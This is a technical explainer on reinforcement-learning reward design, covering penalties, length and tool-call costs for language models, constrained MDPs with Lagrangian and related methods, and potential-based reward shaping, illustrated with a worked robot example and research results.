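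A penalty alone can lead to inaction, just as the robot would press stop if it earned nothing for arriving. Li and Shi found this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean. In three runs, the only signal was a penalty for each proof step that caused an error. The surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, and success fell to almost zero in all three. When they combined the penalty with a credit, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached a 100% success rate. Three signals without any penalty worked in every run.

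Li and Shi conclude that a penalty should target a specific bad action and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps. The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. The choice of rules also matters. On an airline customer-service benchmark, general rules such as confirming before a call led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether, and its performance collapsed. Rules based on the airline's own policy avoided this, but did no better on average than rewarding outcomes alone.

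The evidence comes from small models and from rules that the two researchers wrote themselves. One of them works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service. They have not yet tested the method on live calls.

### Length penalties for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If its reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct solution of 50 tokens gets the same reward as a correct one of 2,000, although the longer one takes more compute to produce. Many developers therefore add a length penalty.

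Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared several such penalties on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Let k be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n the number of tokens and L the maximum length. One reward charges every answer for its length:

r = k − 0.3n/L

Another gives a bonus for short answers, but only if they are right:

r = k + 0.3k(1 − n/L)

With L = 8,000, they give:

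| Answer | Charge on all answers | Bonus for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.925 | 1.225 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 0.775 | 1.075 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.075 | 0 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −0.225 | 0 |

Both rewards favour a short right answer over a long one by 0.15, but they encourage different behaviour on hard questions. Under the first, 6,000 tokens of work reduce the reward by 0.225. If the model could instead give a wrong answer in almost no tokens, the work is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 22.5%. A quick wrong answer plays the same role for the model as the stop button does for the robot. Under the second reward, any chance of success makes the work worthwhile.

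Both the brevity bonus for correct answers and the length penalty on all answers can still favour a shorter but less accurate method. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 90% of the time with 6,000. With the bonus, the short method earns 0.8 × 1.225 = 0.98 on average and the long one 0.9 × 1.075 ≈ 0.97. With the penalty, they earn 0.725 and 0.675. Under either scheme, the model gets more reward by giving up ten percentage points of accuracy.

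Lee and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Charge on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for right answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

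The length penalty on all answers seemed to work at first, with 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens after 400 steps, but accuracy then collapsed. All eight cases with a gradual length penalty on wrong answers ended this way. Lee and colleagues report a collapse even with a penalty weight of 0.01 on wrong answers. But the formula they print for that experiment would reward longer wrong answers, contrary to their description, so that result is hard to interpret.

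GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps to explain the collapse, because it discards the size of the penalty, as it did for the car that crashes. If a group has two wrong answers, of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, their advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same at 3,999 and 4,001 tokens, so even a tiny difference in length pushes the model towards brevity as strongly as a group with one right and one wrong answer pushes it towards correctness. No advantage can exceed about 3.9 in the groups of 16 that Lee and colleagues use, although they describe the advantages as growing without limit when the lengths become similar.

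Groups in which every answer is right have the same problem under the bonus, because their rewards differ only by length. This may be why the second run with the bonus collapsed. Lee and colleagues' adaptive version compares length with a recent average for right answers and reduces the bonus whenever accuracy drops. The model trained this way used 62% fewer tokens than the original model and 48% fewer than the model trained on correctness alone. But accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a drop that is mostly hidden in the overall average.

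### Adjusting the penalty to the question

A fixed-rate length penalty is largest on questions that need a lot of work. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the length of each right answer with the median for right answers to the same question. The penalty is the excess length divided by the median, multiplied by a constant. Before that multiplication, an answer 1,000 tokens longer than the median gets a penalty of 0.5 if the median is 2,000 tokens and 0.17 if it is 6,000.

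Their method, called SWAP, also divides this penalty among the steps of the answer. After each step, it measures how likely the model thinks the correct answer is. Steps that raise this probability receive little of the penalty, and steps that add nothing receive more. The following averages cover six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, with two earlier methods for comparison:

| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
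|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Original model | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| 1.5 billion | LC-R1 | 40.3% | 5,778 |
| 1.5 billion | SWAP | 46.5% | 4,367 |
| 7 billion | Original model | 57.8% | 11,733 |
| 7 billion | L1-Exact | 53.7% | 4,855 |
| 7 billion | SWAP | 59.5% | 5,872 |

Using far fewer tokens therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though it did with the two earlier methods. Some of SWAP's accuracy gain may come from its extra training on mathematics problems rather than from the penalty.

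A simpler penalty may be enough. In *FrogNano*, Microsoft researchers Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a coding agent of the same name with 4 billion parameters. They allowed each successful run N tokens without penalty and gave longer successful runs a reward of 1 − α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens used and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each doubling of length beyond N lowers the reward by the same amount, and failed runs receive no length penalty. The researchers also discarded groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed, so length was never the only difference between the runs in a group. They introduced the penalty in the third of five rounds of training because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer. The penalty limited this growth without a noticeable loss of performance.

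Varying the penalty more finely may not add much. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) modified a method that already penalised individual tokens, reducing the penalty for steps that set up the reasoning and raising it for repeated sentences. The model used 3.13% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed at about 62%.

### Charging for tool calls

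Tool calls can take more computation than they seem to, because a language model has to process each result again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two models on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants and found that 68% of the tool calls could have been deleted or merged with others.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each tool call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earned −1. Even with 16 calls, a right answer earned 0.2, far more than a wrong one. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model made an average of 2.77 calls instead of 6.83, and its accuracy was similar.

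The penalty still affects which calls are worth making. If the model is right 80% of the time after two calls, a third is worthwhile only if it raises this to at least 82.2%. A model that hasn't yet learned to use its tools may gain less than that from almost any call. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can therefore teach a model to avoid tools altogether before it learns when they help. In the *CARE-PO* experiments, a conventional efficiency reward drove a 27-billion-parameter model towards making no calls.

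One remedy is to penalize only the calls beyond an allowance. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the allowance at one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, so the agent can make six calls without penalty on a task whose reference solution uses four. This leaves the agent some room to explore, but the designer has to know in advance roughly how many calls each task needs.

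## Costs kept separate from reward

Subtracting a cost from the reward requires an exchange rate between the two. The owner of the house may not know how many moves a clean rug is worth, but she may know she is willing to clean it after every second trip. She can then leave the rug out of the reward, count the crossings separately and limit them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more extra cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

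maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and b is the budget.

The owner's earlier limit of half a dirty rug per trip is a constraint of this kind, with b = 0.5. At a step cost of 1, the robot's policies compare like this:

| Policy | Expected return | Crossings per trip | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 6 | 1 | No |
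| Always long | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Short with probability p, otherwise long | 2 + 4p | p | If p is at most 0.5 |

The best policy takes each route with probability 1/2 and earns 4 on average. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but here always taking the short route exceeds the budget, and always taking the long route earns only 2.

### A price that adjusts itself

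The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on each unit of cost and adjusts it during training:

1. Start with a price, such as 0.
2. Train the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Measure the policy's average cost.
4. Raise λ if the cost is over the budget and lower it if the cost is under, but never below 0.
5. Go back to step 2.

The fourth step is

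λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − b))

where η sets how fast the price moves. Suppose η is 1, and the robot updates the price after every trip. It always takes the route that is better at the current price, and the short route if they tie:

| Trip | Price λ | Short route minus price | Long route | Choice | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Short | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | Short | 1 |
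| 8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Short | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Short | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Long | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Short | 4.5 |

The robot crosses the rug on all of the first eight trips, then alternates between the routes. Its average approaches 0.5 crossings per trip, but after 100 trips it has crossed 54 times instead of 50. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break the limit while the price is still adapting, so physical systems often need other safeguards during training.

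### Why the right price is not enough

With a penalty of 4, both routes score 2, and so does any mixture of them. A robot that always takes the short route therefore scores the same as one that picks its route by coin toss, even though the first robot crosses the rug twice as often as the owner allows. Below 4 the robot always takes the short route, and above 4 it always takes the long one, so no fixed penalty makes the coin toss score higher than both routes.

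This is a problem for the claim that a designer can replace any constraint with a penalty if she finds the right size. A defender of the claim can point to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). For any price, one can take the best score after subtracting the price of the crossings, then add back the price times the budget. The result is never lower than the best return within the budget:

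| Price λ | Best score after the price | Plus λ × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |

The lowest of these bounds is 4, exactly what the coin toss earns. In general, CMDPs have a zero duality gap under mild conditions, meaning that the lowest bound equals what the best policy earns. The Lagrange multiplier that gives this bound may still not be enough to identify the best policy. The best policy always has the highest score under that multiplier, but other policies may tie with it.

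Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that fixed rewards can fail to single out the best policy even in a simple task. Their agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in the middle, between them. It can stay in either region but has to leave the middle after one step. The best policy chooses between its two available moves with equal probability. If a step in the middle earns 1 and steps in the two regions earn fixed amounts, the agent either neglects at least one region or, when all three amounts are equal, earns the same reward under every policy. They expect such ties to be widespread, because the best policy for a constrained Markov decision process often has to randomise.

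They solve this by adding the price to the state. The agent learns what to do at every price, and the price keeps changing after training, so the robot in the first table would go on alternating between the routes. The price works as a memory because it rises when the robot has crossed the rug too often and falls when the robot has crossed less than the budget allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every limit and the reward comes close to the best possible, with the shortfall shrinking as η gets smaller. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

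So a penalty can serve as a constraint if it keeps changing in response to the budget, but the rule that changes the penalty still contains the constraint. If an engineer stopped updating the penalty and saved the robot's policy, the robot would always take the same route.

Another option is a penalty that grows faster and faster as the average cost approaches the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier of this kind. For the robot, the objective could be

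2 + 4p + 0.1 log(0.5 − p)

which has a single maximum at p = 0.475. The robot would earn 3.9 and stay just inside the budget. This barrier applies to the policy's average cost, so one can't write it as a fixed reward for each step. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also aims for a final policy that is good by itself, without averaging over earlier ones.

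Yang and colleagues mainly criticize the Lagrangian method for reacting only after a violation, which makes costs overshoot and oscillate. On a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 450, their method averaged a cost of 432 ± 16. A Lagrangian method averaged 515 ± 294 and earned less reward.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, checks the cost limit at every update instead of waiting for a penalty weight to adjust. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect the return and the cost. It then picks the change that most increases the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. It also limits how far each update can move the action probabilities, because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy.

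The estimates can still be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest allowed change in the policy and ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. In practice, *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO earned relatively high returns on four simulated safety tasks, but its costs stayed close to the limit or above it.

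### A comparison of methods

In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues compared eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, the robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and in another it has to walk under a low ceiling. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually ten times, and counted it as safe on a task if the final policy's average cost per episode was below 25. The winner on each task was the safe method that earned the most reward.

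| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian price | 2 | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| PPOPID | Price with a more responsive update | 1 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 8 | 62% | 75% | 71% |
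| FOCOPS | Limited policy updates, as in CPO | 6 | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 75% | 38% | 58% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 38% | 12% | 25% |

The fixed penalty was safe as often as the Lagrangian method on the easiest level, but far less often on the hardest. This may be because a fixed penalty large enough for an easy task can be too small for a harder one, while the Lagrangian multiplier can keep rising. The Lagrangian method was the safest overall but rarely earned the most reward.

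The rankings by reward depend partly on tuning. On one task, changing a general PPO setting raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS were less sensitive to tuning.

PPOSauté's poor result is surprising, because the method is designed to keep every episode within its budget, not just the average. In the original version of the method, the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the cost so far, but keeps the penalty bounded, which allows a proof of limits on the lost reward and the violations.

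### When a large enough penalty works

A fixed penalty can enforce a cost limit of zero. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers deterministic systems in which some states count as failures. It proves that, if failure always follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, then under any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn.

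For example, if the robot must never cross the rug, any penalty above 4 makes the long route best. With a budget of zero, the robot has no reason to mix the routes, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the forbidden moves removed.

The penalty may have to be very large if failure comes long after the mistake that caused it. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot that drives off a shelf and breaks when it hits the floor. If the fall takes 50 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted penalty is about 194 times smaller at the point where the robot drives off the edge. The designer would do better to penalise leaving the shelf than hitting the floor.

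The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In another of their examples, a satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward of 1 only for being in that orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 for being near the right height at any speed, it can collect reward on the way to a crash, so the penalty has to be about 111.

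These results assume that the agent finds the exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for neural networks and note that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration. If chance makes some risk of failure unavoidable, they recommend a limit on the risk instead.

A large penalty can also keep an average cost within its limit, but the agent may give up more reward than necessary. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a penalty that is sure to be large enough. For the robot, the formula gives (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8. With this penalty, the robot always takes the long route, which stays within the limit of 0.5 but earns a reward of 2 instead of 4.

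### Average, peak and probability

A limit on average cost may not rule out what the designer is worried about. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes that the owner spends cleaning, and she compares three policies:

| Policy | Average per trip | Largest cost of one move | Chance of over 4 minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute for each of five moves, every trip | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 minutes for one move, on one trip in 10 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
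| 1,000 minutes for one move, on one trip in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A limit of 3 on the average allows only the second policy. A limit of 2 on any single move allows only the first, and a 5% limit on the chance of a trip longer than 4 minutes allows only the third.

Jiang and colleagues handle several such limits by adding the cost so far to the state and penalising trips that exceed the limit. An infinite penalty rules out all such trips. A fixed finite penalty for each one corresponds to a limit on the probability of exceeding the limit, and a penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess. But the designer can't tell directly from the limit she wants how large the penalty should be, so she may have to adjust it by trial and error.

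Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits on the highest cost at any step and argue that the duality gap may not be zero. In their example, an agent can continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, or quit, for a reward of 4 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. An agent with the same chance of quitting at every step must quit at least 20% of the time, so its expected return is at most 25.7, compared with a Lagrangian bound of 64.8.

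However, their proof covers only policies without memory. Suppose the agent makes one random choice at the start, continuing forever with a probability of 80% and quitting immediately otherwise. Its expected peak cost is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its expected return is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, so the gap disappears. In an ordinary CMDP, the agent could do as well as possible without remembering this choice. A limit on the expected peak is also weaker than it sounds, since the cost in this example reaches 0.5 in 80% of runs.

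Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap disappears if that range shrinks to a single value.

### Limits that hold after every history

The robot's coin toss meets its budget when the expected cost is calculated before the toss. If the coin selects the short route, the robot is certain to cross the rug, and its expected cost for the rest of the trip is 1. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected remaining cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur. If that limit is always 0.5 and the robot can't turn back, it has to take the long route every time.

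Gan and Mandal argue that many safety requirements are of this kind. For example, when a robot reaches a narrow passage with people in it, its risk of a collision from then on should be acceptable, no matter how low its average risk was when it set out.

Under such limits, an agent may need to remember where it came from. In their example, the agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Both lead to a third room, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on remaining cost is 0 in the first room and 1 in the other two. An agent without memory can never take the action, because it might have started in the first room. An agent with memory can take it whenever it started in the second room, which gives an expected return of γ/2.

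Finding even an approximately optimal policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Gan and Mandal's algorithm calculates which combinations of future reward and future cost are achievable from each state. The agent carries one such pair as its target and updates it after every step, so it doesn't have to store its whole history. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, with small violations of the cost limits.

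### Several rewards and the Pareto front

With separate reward and cost, each policy has several totals instead of one score. There can also be several rewards, such as one for speed and one for comfort. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy improves one total without making another worse. Stopping is not on the robot's front, because the long route also dirties no rugs and its return is 2 higher. The short route, the long route and every mixture of the two are on the front.

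With crossings on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, this front is a straight line from (0, 2) to (1, 6). Its slope is 4, so a weighted sum that subtracts 4 from the return for each crossing scores all the mixtures equally. With any other penalty per crossing, one of the two ends scores highest. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* concludes that limits and weighted sums trace the same front. That is true here, but only a limit selects a particular point between the ends.

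If the agent can't randomise, a weighted sum can miss points on the front. In the earlier house with three routes, the middle route takes 7 moves and dirties one rug. No weight on dirty rugs makes it the best route, but a limit of one dirty rug per trip does, because the limit rules out the short route, and the long route takes 8 moves.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies limits to language models that have several objectives, maximising one while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. For example, a developer could train a model to be as helpful as possible with a minimum score for harmlessness, then vary the minimum to see how much each increase reduces helpfulness.

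## Reward shaping and changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Penalties and limits change which policy is best. A designer may also want to change the reward without changing the best policy, usually to speed up learning. If the robot gets only negative rewards until it reaches the goal, it has to reach the goal by luck before it can learn that doing so earns a reward of 10. Rewarding it for progress along the way could help. This extra reward is called a shaping reward, and it is safe only if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

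### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because it leaves the ranking of trajectories and gambles unchanged. It can still affect learning. For example, tripling the rewards would triple the size of policy-gradient updates.

Adding a constant to the reward for every move is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if all trajectories have the same length. With c = 1 and d = 2, adding 1 per move raises the short route's return from 4 to 8 and the long route's from 2 to 10, so the robot switches to the long route. In a task that never ends, adding k to every step raises every discounted return by k/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

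### Bonuses that make circling profitable

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and no extra penalty for moves away from it. A step forward then gives 1 − c and a step back gives −c, for a total of 1 − 2c. If c is below 0.5, the robot can keep increasing its return by pacing back and forth. On the long route, the first two moves lead away from the goal and the other six lead towards it. At c = 0.25 and d = 2, this route is the best direct trip, with a return of 8 + 6 = 14, but 40 pairs of paces return 20 and leave the robot where it started.

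If c is above 0.5, pacing lowers the return, but the bonus can still change which route is best because it adds 4 to the short route's return and 6 to the long route's. At c = 0.75 and d = 2, the short route has the higher return without the bonus (5 against 4), but the long route has the higher return with it (10 against 9).

The best-known case is a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move earns a reward of −1, arriving earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn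 1, so an agent that circles for long enough earns more than one that arrives.

Bonuses for progress remain common, for instance in published rewards for self-driving cars, and language models that write reward functions produce them too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer trajectories or a late finish. Paying a bonus only once, at a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change the ranking of policies. For example, one bonus of 3 halfway along the robot's long route would raise that route's return from 2 to 5, above the short route's 4.

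### Shaping with a potential function

To stop the pacing, the designer could charge as much for a move away from the goal as she pays for a move towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Their theorem is that, whatever the potential function, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original one.

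The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the trajectory ends, the designer can make it zero by giving every end state a potential of 0. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, and this amount depends only on the starting state.

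Suppose there is no discounting and the robot's potential in each state is minus the fewest moves needed to reach the goal. The start has a potential of −4, because the short route takes four moves. Early on the long route, the quickest way to the goal is to turn back.

| | Short route | Long route | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentials along the way | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −4, −5, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −4, 0 |
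| Shaping rewards | Four of +1 | Two of −1, then six of +1 | One of +4 |
| Total shaping | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Return before shaping | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Return after shaping | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Every trip gains 4, so the ranking doesn't change. Pacing gains 1 on the way forward and loses 1 on the way back.

With discounting, a loop can earn positive shaping reward without increasing the total, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.9, the robot's first step forward earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. Stepping back earns −0.6, or −0.54 after discounting, so the loop earns 0.76. But the loop delays the rest of the trip by two moves, which reduces the shaping rewards for that part to 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The total is 4, the same as without the loop.

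The cancellation works only if the shaping reward and the return use the same discounting. Some methods for temporal-logic tasks discount only the steps on which the agent reaches an accepting state of the automaton. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that the potential differences still need ordinary discounting at every step.

The sum can start from any state, so shaping lowers the value of each state, and of every action in that state, by the state's potential. The advantages therefore don't change. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* also conclude that a policy within some margin of optimal before shaping is within the same margin afterwards. The notes credit Evan Porteus with a similar result for costs in 1975, more than twenty years before Ng and his co-authors.

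### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any shaping reward without this form makes a wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities and some original reward. Such a shaping reward may still be harmless in the designer's actual task.

For example, suppose the robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for setting out on the short route. No potential function can produce this bonus, because the other trips gain nothing. At c = 1 and d = 2, the short route is already the best, and the bonus raises its return from 4 to 4.5. At c = 0.45, the short route returns 6.2 without the bonus and the long route returns 6.4. The bonus raises the short route's return to 6.7, so the robot wrongly takes the short route.

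A designer who knows the environment can choose from a wider range of shaping rewards. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment allows some shaping rewards that aren't potential-based but still leave the best policy unchanged. Without knowing the environment, a designer can be sure only that potential-based shaping is safe.

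### End states

The potential of an end state has to be 0, and designers can easily get this wrong. If the robot presses stop at the start, it is still four moves from the goal, so a program that calculates the potential from the robot's position would return −4. At c = 2.5 and d = 2, where the robot should stop at once, this mistake has the following effect:

| | True return | Shaped, stop state at 0 | Shaped, stop state at −4 |
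|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long route | −10 | −6 | −6 |
| Stop | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the wrong potential, stopping no longer gains 4, and the robot takes a trip that isn't worth making.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a similar example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. To prevent this, the potential of each end state has to be 0. Setting only the last step's shaping reward to zero doesn't solve the problem, since the step before it could have the same fault.

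Grześ applies the same rule to the state in which a time limit cuts an episode short, though that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Breaking the rule matters less when episodes are long and rewards are discounted. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a limit of 324 steps, at which the leftover term is at most γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4% of it when γ = 0.99.

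End states also explain why adding a constant to every reward changed the robot's route. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding k to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of k/(γ − 1) in every state. For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −10. Since end states need a potential of 0, the last move would have to gain 10 instead of 1 to keep the ranking of policies unchanged.

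### The same best policy at a different speed

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering the agent away from the useful parts of the environment.

In theory, the best potential is the optimal value function. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that with this potential, every best action has an expected reward of exactly 0 and every other action a negative one. At c = 1 and d = 2, the robot would get 0 for setting out on the short route, −2 for the long route and −4 for stopping, which are the advantages of these actions under the best policy. Even crossing the rug would earn −3 + 9 − 6 = 0. The agent could then recognise a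 mistake without waiting for its consequences. But a designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice she has to estimate them. For a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and his co-authors estimated the value of a square as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

A reasonable estimate can still mislead the agent early in training. With the potential in the robot's table, pressing stop immediately earns 4, while the first move on the short route earns −1 + 1 = 0. The short route earns more in total, 8 compared with 4, but a robot that has never reached the goal has not learned this. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes the same problem in a grid with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step in the right direction earns at most 0.12 in shaping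 reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying in the lava and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so they differ only in the original reward.

Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states can fix this. If the robot's designer adds 4, the start's potential is 0 and stopping there brings no extra reward. The first three moves of the short route still gain 1 each, and the last one loses 3. If she adds 14 instead, the last move loses 13, which turns its reward from 9 into −4 and makes arriving look like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko use this kind of reasoning to derive limits for the potential. For a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with all stored values starting at 0, the potential should stay between 0 and 1.

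Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 why the starting values matter. For simple Q-learning with a table of values, shaping has the same effect on behaviour as using the potentials as starting values and leaving the rewards alone. This holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, as the greedy rule does. Müller and Kudenko tested how much the starting values can interfere with shaping in a 25-by-25 grid, even when the potential is ideal because it equals the optimal values. An agent whose stored values began at 0 soon found short paths, but agents whose values began at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

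### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A designer may know something about actions rather than states, for example that the short route is usually a good choice. She can then use a potential Φ(s, a), but shaping lowers each action's value by that action's potential. Suppose setting out on the short route has a potential of 3 and every other action has 0. The short route's value falls from 4 to 1, while the long route's stays at 2. If the robot compared these values directly, it would wrongly choose the long route, so it has to add the potential back before choosing.

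Potentials can also change during training, for example as the agent's value estimates improve. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policies stay the same if each step adds the new state's potential on arrival and subtracts the potential the old state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose the robot reaches a square with potential −3, and the designer changes the potential to −1 before the robot leaves. If the robot's next step subtracts −1 instead of −3, the two terms no longer cancel and the return contains an extra −2.

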